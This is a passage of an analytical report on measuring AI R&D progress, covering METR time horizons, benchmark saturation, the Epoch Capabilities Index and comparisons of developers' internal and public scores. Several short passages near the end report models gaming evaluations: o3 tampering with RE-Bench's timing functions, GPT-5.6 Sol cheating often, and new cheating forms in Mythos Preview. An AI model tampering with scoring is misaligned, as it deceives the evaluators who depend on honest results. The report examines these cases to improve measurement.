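The same multiple of human time can also mean different increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose steadily with each doubling. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model generation whose horizon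 crossed the two-to-30-minute range would seem to have improved greatly even if its abilities had improved only slightly. This is a bigger problem for early models than for recent ones, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

### How saturation hides an acceleration

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, because the failures set an upper limit on the estimate of its ability. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The horizons of models it had already measured also shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, so anyone comparing horizons needs to know which version of the suite produced them.

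The new tasks solved the problem only briefly. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra also noted that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

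That interval is too wide to show whether progress has sped up. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, the horizon had doubled in about two months, far faster than the earlier rate of slightly less than two doublings a year. If it was 5.3 hours, the horizon had barely changed, and if it was 66 hours, it had doubled roughly every 20 days. The newsletter Understanding AI therefore concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artifact.

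If Anthropic had announced at the time that its private tests showed progress at twice the usual speed, METR's result would have been compatible with that claim, but also with no acceleration at all. The result was so imprecise that it would have given the claim almost no support.

The same thing happens on a benchmark with a simple percentage score. On a test of 75 independent tasks, normal progress might take the next model to 97% and doubled progress to 99%. That 2-point gap is one and a half tasks, and the standard error of the score would be about 1.6 points, so one result could not distinguish normal from doubled progress. On a harder test, where the predictions were 40% and 60%, the standard error would be about 5.8 points and the 20-point gap would usually be visible. Impossible tasks, like those in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, worsen the problem by lowering the highest possible score.

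Saturation is now common well beyond AI R&D. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. These tests can now show little about a later model except whether it is worse.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added tasks that would take people much longer than those in the old suite, and open-ended tasks that require judgment.

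Rapid growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

Whether that counts as an acceleration depends on the baseline. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 averaged roughly seven months, which means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and the number of doublings per year has almost doubled since then. But news reports on the update put the doubling time in METR's earlier chart at about four months, and compared with that, the rate has risen by only about 11%. An outsider could therefore use the same public result to support or dispute a claim that the rate of progress has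 doubled. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate it has seen without significant help from AI, so the 2019 to 2025 average would be the wrong baseline for that threshold if progress had already sped up for reasons other than AI help.

METR cannot easily pay many experts to spend a week or more on each of the longer tasks, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR overestimated every time by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would still be right. If it overestimated the times for the longest tasks by more than the others, growth would look too fast. Overestimating only the longest tasks' times by a factor of two would add one doubling, or 3.6 months of apparent progress.

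Models did worse on tasks that need judgment and offer no quick way to check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. However, METR placed the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

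These results cover deciding what is worth studying and how to study it, a part of AI R&D that the older benchmarks mostly omit. Models are probably weak at this partly because developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, whereas a research plan may take months to prove good or bad. METR cannot yet estimate how fast models are improving at such tasks, because it has only a few of them and their scores depend on human opinion.

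There is a similar gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work inside the companies. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate. The figures Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

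Those ratios overstate the demonstrated error in METR's measurements, because Naam estimated the horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index instead of using METR's direct measurements. The human times may also not be comparable. An employee who knows a codebase might finish in 30 minutes what would take METR's newcomer several hours, so the same work would count as a much shorter task inside the company. Some of the tasks that employees give to models may also be impossible. Even so, a ratio above 30 is large, and the internal results are less flattering than the public ones, which is the opposite of what an outsider worried about inflated company figures would expect.

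## Putting internal and public scores on one scale

A model that scores 60% on its developer's private suite and 71% on a public benchmark may be doing equally well on both, because the private suite may be harder. Gains are also hard to compare. A rise from 90% to 95% removes half of a model's failures, while a rise from 40% to 50% removes only a sixth of them, even though it is twice as large in percentage points.

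Statisticians often convert percentages into log-odds to account for this. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A rise from 40% to 50% is 0.41 in log-odds, and a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75, nearly twice as much. But an outsider cannot work out from log-odds alone how much harder one test is than another.

### Item response theory

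Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical model that places test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty on one scale. Researchers in educational testing developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public score that combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

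expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The log-odds of the expected score are *a*(*C* − *D*), so each extra point of capability raises them by *a*.

The slope determines how sharply a test separates models close to its own level. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

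| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The weaker model scores higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and the stronger model does the reverse, although the tests are equally difficult. The formula predicts both of the stronger model's scores, 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, but an outsider who saw only those two scores might suspect an error in one of them.

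The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and according to its *FAQ*, only differences between models and changes in the rate of progress are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which it computes mostly from internal benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Anthropic released two models with that name and at first used the wrong one. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic corrected this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Such a mistake shifts every score and may stretch the scale, but it doesn't change the ratio between two rates of progress, because any stretching multiplies both rates by the same factor.

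The assumed curve matters more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind, itself a developer. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well. On a straight line, the rise from 40% to 50% counts for twice as much as the rise from 90% to 95%, but in log-odds it counts for about half as much. The claim that 10 points mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale therefore depends partly on a choice of curve that the data do not settle.

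### Linking two tests

The method can measure how much harder one test is than another only if some models have taken both. Suppose a model scores 50% on a public test and 27% on a private one, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The log-odds are 0 and about −1, so the private test is about 10 points harder. We can then use that difference to compare a second model that took only the public test with a third that took only the private one.

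A single shared model links the tests only weakly. If each of those tests had 100 tasks, chance alone would give the 10-point difference a standard error of about 3 points. Nine shared models with similar scores would reduce that error to about 1 point. Scores near 0% or 100% help very little, because at a slope of 0.1 the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 7 index points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

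Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Anthropic has a harder problem with the AECI, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic calls the link between Epoch AI's data and its own "sparse" because few models and tests appear in both, and it warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

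The number of models needed may not be very large. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulties of individual questions from 12 models, then re-estimated them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. However, leaving out one model at a time would not reveal an error that all 12 share.

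Shared errors are a concern with private suites because a developer may have run them only on its own models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If Anthropic linked a private coding suite to the public scale using only Claude models, their particular strength in coding would make the suite look easier than it is, and predictions for another company's models would be too high. Comparisons between successive Claude models would be less affected if their advantage in coding stayed about the same.

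### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer reports that its new model scores 60% on an internal suite with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. An outsider wants to know whether that score is consistent with the model's result on a public test with a difficulty of 150 and the same slope.

The log-odds of 60% are 0.405. Dividing by the slope gives 4.05, so the model's capability is about 159, four points above the suite's difficulty. That is about nine points above the public test's difficulty, so the formula predicts a public score of σ(0.1 × 9.05), or about 71%.

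The outsider runs the public test and measures 60%, with a standard error of 4 points. The 11-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.8). Statisticians usually treat a *z* above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer's figure looks too high.

But the prediction is also uncertain. If the difference in difficulty between the tests is uncertain by 3 points, as in the link through one shared model, the predicted score is uncertain by about 6 percentage points. The combined standard error is then √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 percentage points, and *z* falls to about 1.6, so the same gap is now weak evidence of a problem.

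Running the public test many more times would not change this result much. Even if the outsider measured the public score perfectly, the 6 points of uncertainty in the prediction would keep *z* just below 2. Running other models on both tests would be more useful, but only the developer can arrange that.

Six points may also be too low. The benchmark scores predicted by Ho and colleagues' model were typically off by about 10 points. Using 10 points instead of 6 would make *z* about 1, and a gap of this size would be quite ordinary. There would also be almost no gap if the public test's true slope were 0.05, because the predicted score would then be 61%.

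### The slope ratio

The slope ratio can show whether progress has sped up, which a single score cannot. It is the recent rate of improvement on an index divided by the earlier rate. Analysts usually calculate it by taking the models that set a new record when they came out, fitting one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones, and dividing the second slope by the first. The date where the lines meet is the breakpoint.

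Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. Of the 5,000 breakpoints it tried, April 8, 2024 fitted best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. In the middle 90% of results, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the breakpoint from March 2023 to August 2024. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling. When Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons, progress sped up by only 40%, with a breakpoint in October 2024.

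The choice of breakpoint can change the ratio greatly when one strong model comes at the end. In another invented example, an index has risen by 12 points a year, and the newest model is 5 points above that trend. If the breakpoint is at a model released a year earlier, the recent rate is 17 points a year and the ratio is 1.4. If it is at a model released three months earlier, the index has risen by 8 points in a quarter of a year, which is a rate of 32 points a year and a ratio of 2.7. From the same scores, an outsider could conclude either that progress had sped up moderately or that its rate had more than doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints on the AECI, and its ratios ran from 1.86 to 4.3.

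The ratio also depends on which models the analyst includes. Ho and colleagues found a ratio of 1.95 using only data from 2023 onwards, and about 1.7 after adding earlier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the record-setters by type instead of date, fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and another to non-reasoning models. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6, a ratio of about 2.2 when calculated from the unrounded rates. The line for non-reasoning models runs until February 2025 and includes GPT-4.5, which scored below o1, a reasoning model from two months earlier. An analysis that kept only overall record-setters would have excluded GPT-4.5.

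The choice of tests is harder for an outsider to check, especially if some are private. Ho and colleagues recalculated the yearly rate of progress 100 times, each time dropping benchmarks at random. The full set gave 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and 95% of the recalculated rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. If a developer measured its earlier rate with a selection at the bottom of that range and its recent rate with one at the top, the recent rate would appear about 1.5 times as high even without any acceleration.

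Developers might also inflate a public index by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from recent benchmarks that major developers had reported and once from recent benchmarks they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the study did not establish any inflation.

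Ho and colleagues also tested the slope-ratio method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months when all the models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a true doubling happened in one period out of five and the method always caught it, about 60% of its alarms would still be false at a false-alarm rate of 38%. A high slope ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that a developer has doubled its rate of progress.

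### Epoch's study of acceleration

A line with a break in it will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit is weak evidence that progress changed speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by testing how well different curves predicted later results. It used four measures of progress:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
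- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in several benchmarks by using IRT
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, one had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line that could have a break. The other five bent upwards at different speeds, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

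Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next observation to the early data and repeated the process until it reached the end of the dataset. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also tried four ways of selecting the models. One included all record-setters, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main conclusions held each time.

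Three of the four measures, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not separate the effects of reasoning from those of heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, which arrived within the same few months.

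On WeirdML, a single straight line made the best predictions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code there, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, WeirdML is the closest of the four to machine-learning research, so outsiders should be cautious about assuming that AI R&D skills sped up as much as mathematics did.

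The three positive results are also not fully independent. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

As with METR's time horizons, the ratio depends on the baseline. A developer that compares its progress with the years before reasoning models may find a ratio near 2 even if its progress has been steady since 2024. If the baseline is the faster rate since 2024, doubling it would mean gaining about 28 points a year on the public index.

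Epoch AI's September update shows no second acceleration up to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, close to the trend. If the trend continued, a record-setting model released on December 3, 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175. A model would have to be more than five months ahead of the trend to score above 175.

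## Internal and public scores for the same models

OpenAI's system cards report private and public test scores for the same models, so a reader can compare the two without running any tests. Newer models generally score higher on both kinds of test. But when two models come from the same few months, one often scores higher on the private tests and the other on the public tests. OpenAI has also changed its tests so often that few scores can be compared across more than two cards.

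### OpenAI's scores from February 2025 to March 2026

The table starts with OpenAI's (2025) card for GPT-4.5. OpenAI gives many scores only in charts, so some cells show a model's rank instead of its score. Deep research and ChatGPT agent are OpenAI products that use tools to carry out long tasks. A dash means the card does not list the test among its measures of self-improvement.

| Test | GPT-4.5 (Feb. 2025) | o3 and o4-mini (Apr. 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug. 2025) | GPT-5.2-Codex (Dec. 2025) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (Mar. 2026) |
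|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private:** pull requests | 35 points below deep research | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% | GPT-5 highest | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking | Slightly above other models (Monorepo-Bench) |
| **Private:** interview questions | Similar to o1 on multiple choice | Near-perfect on coding | – | – | – |
| **Private:** research bottlenecks | – | – | GPT-5 highest, 2% | Level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex highest, 8.33% |
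| **Public:** MLE-bench | 11%, tied with o1, o3-mini and deep research | – | ChatGPT agent highest, 9% (30 competitions) | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, above GPT-5 (30 competitions) | Well above other models (30 competitions) |
| **Public:** PaperBench | – | o4-mini 24%, o1 23%, o3 18% | GPT-5 highest (10 papers) | GPT-5.2-Codex highest (10 papers) | – |
| **Public:** SWE-Lancer, coding jobs | 20%; deep research about 46% | o4-mini earned $56,375 | ChatGPT agent highest (updated jobs) | – | – |
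| **Public:** SWE-bench Verified | 38%; deep research 68% | o3 71%, without safeguards | GPT-5 and its mini version highest | – | – |

A reader who ignored the changes would conclude from the MLE-bench scores that AI was getting worse at Kaggle. The best agent at the benchmark's launch, which used o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. The finished o1 scored 11% in February 2025, and the best score in August was 9%. The August score comes from a different set of tasks, because OpenAI had cut the 75 competitions to 30 that it considered interesting and diverse and that needed less than 50 GB of data and less than 10 hours. The earlier drop is harder to explain, because o1-preview and o1 both used the AIDE harness and OpenAI gave no reason for the drop.

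The other public tests changed too. OpenAI cut PaperBench from 20 papers to the 10 that needed less than 10 GB of outside data. It ran GPT-5 on them at high reasoning effort but was using "Extra High" by December. SWE-Lancer's makers updated its jobs in July 2025, and the GPT-5 card includes scores only for the coding jobs, not the manager tasks.

The 3.9-point difference on SWE-bench Verified between o3's 71% and the 74.9% in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 is not a reliable measure of how much better the new model was. The o3 result came from a version without the usual safeguards, while the GPT-5 result came from the ordinary version, at a lower verbosity than OpenAI used in the GPT-5 card.

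Two cards seem to contradict each other. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 had earned $144,500 on SWE-Lancer's manager tasks, more than o1. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that o1 "remains the highest earning model" on those tasks, with $137,125. OpenAI may have left GPT-4.5 out of the later comparison or rerun the models, but it does not say so.

### Whether the tests rank the models alike

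Private and public scores agree most closely in the GPT-4.5 card. Deep research beat GPT-4.5 by 35 points on OpenAI's pull requests, by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and by about 26 points on SWE-Lancer's coding jobs. All three tests involve changing existing code, so we would expect similar gaps if the private test measured roughly the same skill as the public ones.

MLE-bench doesn't fit, because deep research and GPT-4.5 both scored 11% there. On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from GPT-4.5's 38% to deep research's 68% is about 1.2 in log-odds. The same rise from 11% would have put deep research at about 30% on MLE-bench. With 75 competitions, the standard error of the gap between 11% and 30% is about 6 points, so chance probably didn't hide a 19-point gap. The harness might have, because OpenAI ran GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini in the Kaggle harness AIDE but ran deep research in a general harness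 for editing and debugging files. Deep research may therefore be the stronger model and have tied because its harness was unsuitable.

The o3 card has more reversals. On PaperBench, o4-mini beat o3, and so did the older o1, which scored 23%, five points above o3. Yet o3 had the highest pull-request score. On SWE-Lancer, o4-mini earned $56,375 from coding jobs but at most $14,250 as a manager, far less than any other model in that role. OpenAI found that it often misidentified the cause of a bug and so chose the wrong proposal. METR's time horizons, about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 for o4-mini, put the two models in the same order as the pull-request test.

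In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex matched GPT-5.2 Thinking on pull requests and beat it on PaperBench. Compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex did worse on MLE-bench, better on PaperBench and the same on the bottleneck questions. These tests are small, with one competition worth 3.3 points on the shortened MLE-bench and one paper worth a tenth of the score on the shortened PaperBench.

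Public tests also give different estimates of how much better a new model is. Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model built for long-running tasks* reports that the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 66.3% on SWE-Lancer. The commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* gives the new model's scores as 77.9% and 79.9%. In log-odds, the gain on SWE-Lancer is about three times the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Both tests are public, but if one had been private, an outsider might have suspected OpenAI of exaggerating.

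So few comparisons cannot prove much either way. Two unrelated tests would by chance put two models in the same order half the time, three models one time in six and four models one time in 24. Agreement on models released further apart is even weaker evidence, because nearly all scores rise as models improve. A coding test and a chemistry test would probably both rank GPT-5.4 above GPT-4.5. The useful comparisons are between models released at about the same time, and each card contains only a few.

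Scores on the different tests did not jump at the same time in March 2026. OpenAI found GPT-5.4 Thinking "significantly better" than the comparison models on MLE-bench but only slightly better on Monorepo-Bench, and it did not beat the older GPT-5.2-Codex on the bottleneck questions. OpenAI left GPT-5.3-Codex out of the MLE-bench comparison because of infrastructure problems, so some of the MLE-bench jump may have come one model earlier. A match would not have meant much, because five cards have only four intervals between them, and the largest jumps on two unrelated tests would fall in the same interval a quarter of the time.

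### o3-mini's failure on pull requests

The clearest divergence between private and public scores came in early 2025 from o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It scored near zero on OpenAI's private pull-request test but did well on public coding tests. On MLE-bench, it tied with deep research, which had the best pull-request score at the time.

OpenAI's suspected causes, poor instruction-following and badly formatted tool calls, would explain the tie on MLE-bench, where AIDE asks the model for complete programs and runs them itself, so the model does not have to call tools. They fit SWE-bench Verified less well, because o3-mini could evidently use some tools when OpenAI ran it on that benchmark in its own tool-based harness. If the explanation is right, the pull-request harness must have been harder for o3-mini to use, or its instructions harder to follow.

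o3 and o4-mini followed instructions and used tools better, and they scored 44% and 39%. That is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but both were also newer models that wrote better code, so their scores don't show which improvement mattered. OpenAI could have tested its explanation by running o3-mini again with software that corrected the format of its tool calls. It reports no such test. The grading correction it made at about that time is too small to be the cause.

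Pull-request scores for OpenAI's small models rose from near zero to 39% within a few months. If OpenAI's explanation is right, much of that gain came from calling tools correctly. Someone who plotted only these models might instead see a sudden gain in the ability to do OpenAI's engineering work, or even a sign that AI R&D was about to accelerate. An outsider could have told from o3-mini's public scores that its private score was unusually low, so this is one of the few cases where comparing the two revealed a probable measurement problem.

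### Pull requests and research bottlenecks

GPT-5's scores on two of OpenAI's private tests differ by more than most private scores differ from public ones. GPT-5 had the highest score in its card on both tests, with 2% on the bottleneck questions and presumably at least 44% on the pull requests, since o3 had scored 44% on those four months earlier.

The difference between 44% and 2% is about 3.7 in log-odds. If both tests had a slope of 0.1 on Epoch AI's scale, the bottleneck questions would be about 36 points harder than the pull requests. Closing that gap would take more than two years at the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI measured after April 2024. This is only a rough estimate, because the slopes are unknown and some of the bottleneck questions turned out to be impossible. Still, OpenAI could truthfully have described GPT-5 as able to make nearly half of a sample of its engineers'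 code changes, or as almost unable to diagnose the problems that delay its research.

There is a similar gap between scores on the bottleneck questions and on public coding tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but on the bottleneck questions it was level with GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 8.33%. A SWE-bench task starts with a description of the problem, so a high score is weak evidence of a model's ability to find out what went wrong.

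The rise from 2% to 8.33% may come from very few correct answers. If OpenAI gave each model three attempts per problem, GPT-5 succeeded once and GPT-5.2-Codex five times. Those five successes could come from only two problems, one solved three times and the other twice.

OpenAI's method of calculating margins of error can hide this weakness. According to the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI repeatedly draws random samples from a model's attempts at each problem and measures how much the average varies. It warns that this can underestimate the uncertainty for very small tests, because the set of problems stays the same. Suppose a model always solves one of 20 problems and never solves the others. Every sample then gives 5%, so the calculated margin of error is zero. But the model might solve none, or three, of another 20 problems of the same kind.

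### The new tests since July 2026

Most of the old series end in July 2026, when OpenAI introduced its new suite with GPT-5.6. Two earlier models have scores from both suites, which is enough for only a rough conversion between old and new scores. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench and the bottleneck questions in April, as well as on the new debugging test, and it included GPT-5.4 in the debugging results for GPT-5.6.

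The public benchmarks in the new suite have changed too much for direct comparison with outside results. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original competitions and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026. A model can now submit up to three times and see its result on the hidden test data, which the original agents could not do. The score is now the rank of the model's solution among a set of strong solutions, rather than a share of medals. OpenAI produces that set using a harness with extra computing power. If OpenAI regenerates the set with a better model, the same solution will get a lower score.

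PostTrainBench Lite uses 12 of the model and benchmark combinations from the full public test, and gives a model five hours instead of ten to improve a small open-source model. OpenAI uses the same scoring formula as RE-Bench, with the base model scoring 0 and an instruction-tuned version of it, the reference, scoring 1, but does not let scores fall outside that range. A result above the reference scores the same as one that matches it, so the test will stop measuring progress once models regularly reach the reference.

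OpenAI's debugging test shows the largest recent gain that has exact figures. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% in April 2026, and OpenAI reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra in September. We can compare this with the public trend. At 15.5 points a year, the public index would rise by about 5.6 points in the four and a half months between the two releases. The expected debugging score then depends on the test's slope:

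| Slope of the debugging test | Expected score in September |
|---|---|
| 0.08, as for WeirdML | about 61% |
| 0.10 | about 64% |
| 0.21, as for ARC-AGI | about 77% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is well above the public trend with the lowest slope and almost exactly on it with the highest. OpenAI could estimate the slope by publishing the scores of several older models on the same 41 bugs. Without those scores, a gain of 27.5 points in less than five months is compatible with steady public progress. OpenAI may also have calculated the two scores differently, since it described only the earlier one as a median.

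Public measurements of the newest models also have problems. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider it robust. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is therefore not fully independent confirmation of OpenAI's scores.

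Public benchmarks also rank GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in different orders. The software developer Willison noted that Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, while Fable 5 scored 80%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reported scores of 53.6 for Sol and 40.5 for Fable 5.

OpenAI had just published an audit which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and Willison suggested that Sol's poor result might explain the audit's timing. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. Fable 5 scored 80%, so either it passed some of the broken tasks or OpenAI's estimate is too high. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too lenient or if it reproduces the original solution from its training data.

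The GPT-6 Astra card documents a case of a model remembering an answer, although in cybersecurity rather than AI R&D. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it and instead used a different flaw it recalled from 2024. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score. On Sandbox Bench, a private test made almost entirely of previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets. The two tests have different targets, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. But the example shows that a model can score lower on its developer's private test because the public score is too high.

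### Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's private tests also show different amounts of improvement between its models. The Claude Mythos Preview card reports a 399× speedup on the kernel task, up from 190× for Claude Opus 4.6, but the score on internal suite 2 rose only from 0.612 to 0.65. Anthropic judged that the model's overall gains were above the earlier trend. The kernel result seems to support this, but the suite 2 result is little evidence for it.

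The size of the kernel gain depends on the scale used. The new kernel is 2.1 times as fast as the old one. On Anthropic's scale of human working time, the result rose from just under eight hours to more than 40. But if Anthropic had used the formula from OpenAI's NanoGPT test, which measures the share of running time saved, the score would have risen only from 0.995 to 0.997. An outsider could therefore find the gain far above or far below a public trend, depending on the scale.

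The comparison between 190× and 399× is fair in that both models used the standard harness. But switching Opus 4.6 to the experimental harness had about as much effect as changing the model. If Anthropic had used that harness only for Mythos Preview, most readers could not have told how much of the improvement came from the model.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on the compiler task, while METR's public estimate of the time horizon was higher for Opus 4.6, though very imprecise. A lower score on one engineering task is not good evidence that the newer model was worse overall. But when results differ like this, a developer could make progress look faster or slower by choosing which private tests to publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result that went down.

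The context-length bug that led Anthropic to rerun the Opus 4.6 tests could also have distorted the comparison between models. A context that is too short can lower a score on long tasks, because the model loses access to its earlier work. If Anthropic had fixed the bug only for Mythos Preview, the new model's advantage would probably have looked larger than it was. Outsiders could not have found this error from the published scores, because they would expect an older model to score low.

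The two new forms of cheating that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview are also a risk for public tests. OpenAI reported that when METR tested o3 on RE-Bench's kernel task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs, in some cases by changing the functions that measured time.

Testers who catch cheating must still decide how to count it. METR counted o3's successful cheats as failures, whereas Anthropic excluded the attempts it flagged. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which five succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and two fail. Its score is 50% if the cheats count as failures, 71% if the tester discards them and 80% if nobody notices them. Private and public scores could therefore differ by 21 points for the same behaviour, even if both testers caught every cheat.

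## Repeating a developer's test from outside

Epoch AI checked the reported GPQA Diamond scores of eight developers' models by running the test itself. GPQA Diamond is a public set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI chose each developer's strongest model among those it had already tested, all released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

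Epoch AI used the standard error of its own measurement to calculate *z* for each difference, and *z* was between −1 and 1 for every model. The last column of the table is 1.96 times the standard error.

| Model | Reported | Measured | Difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
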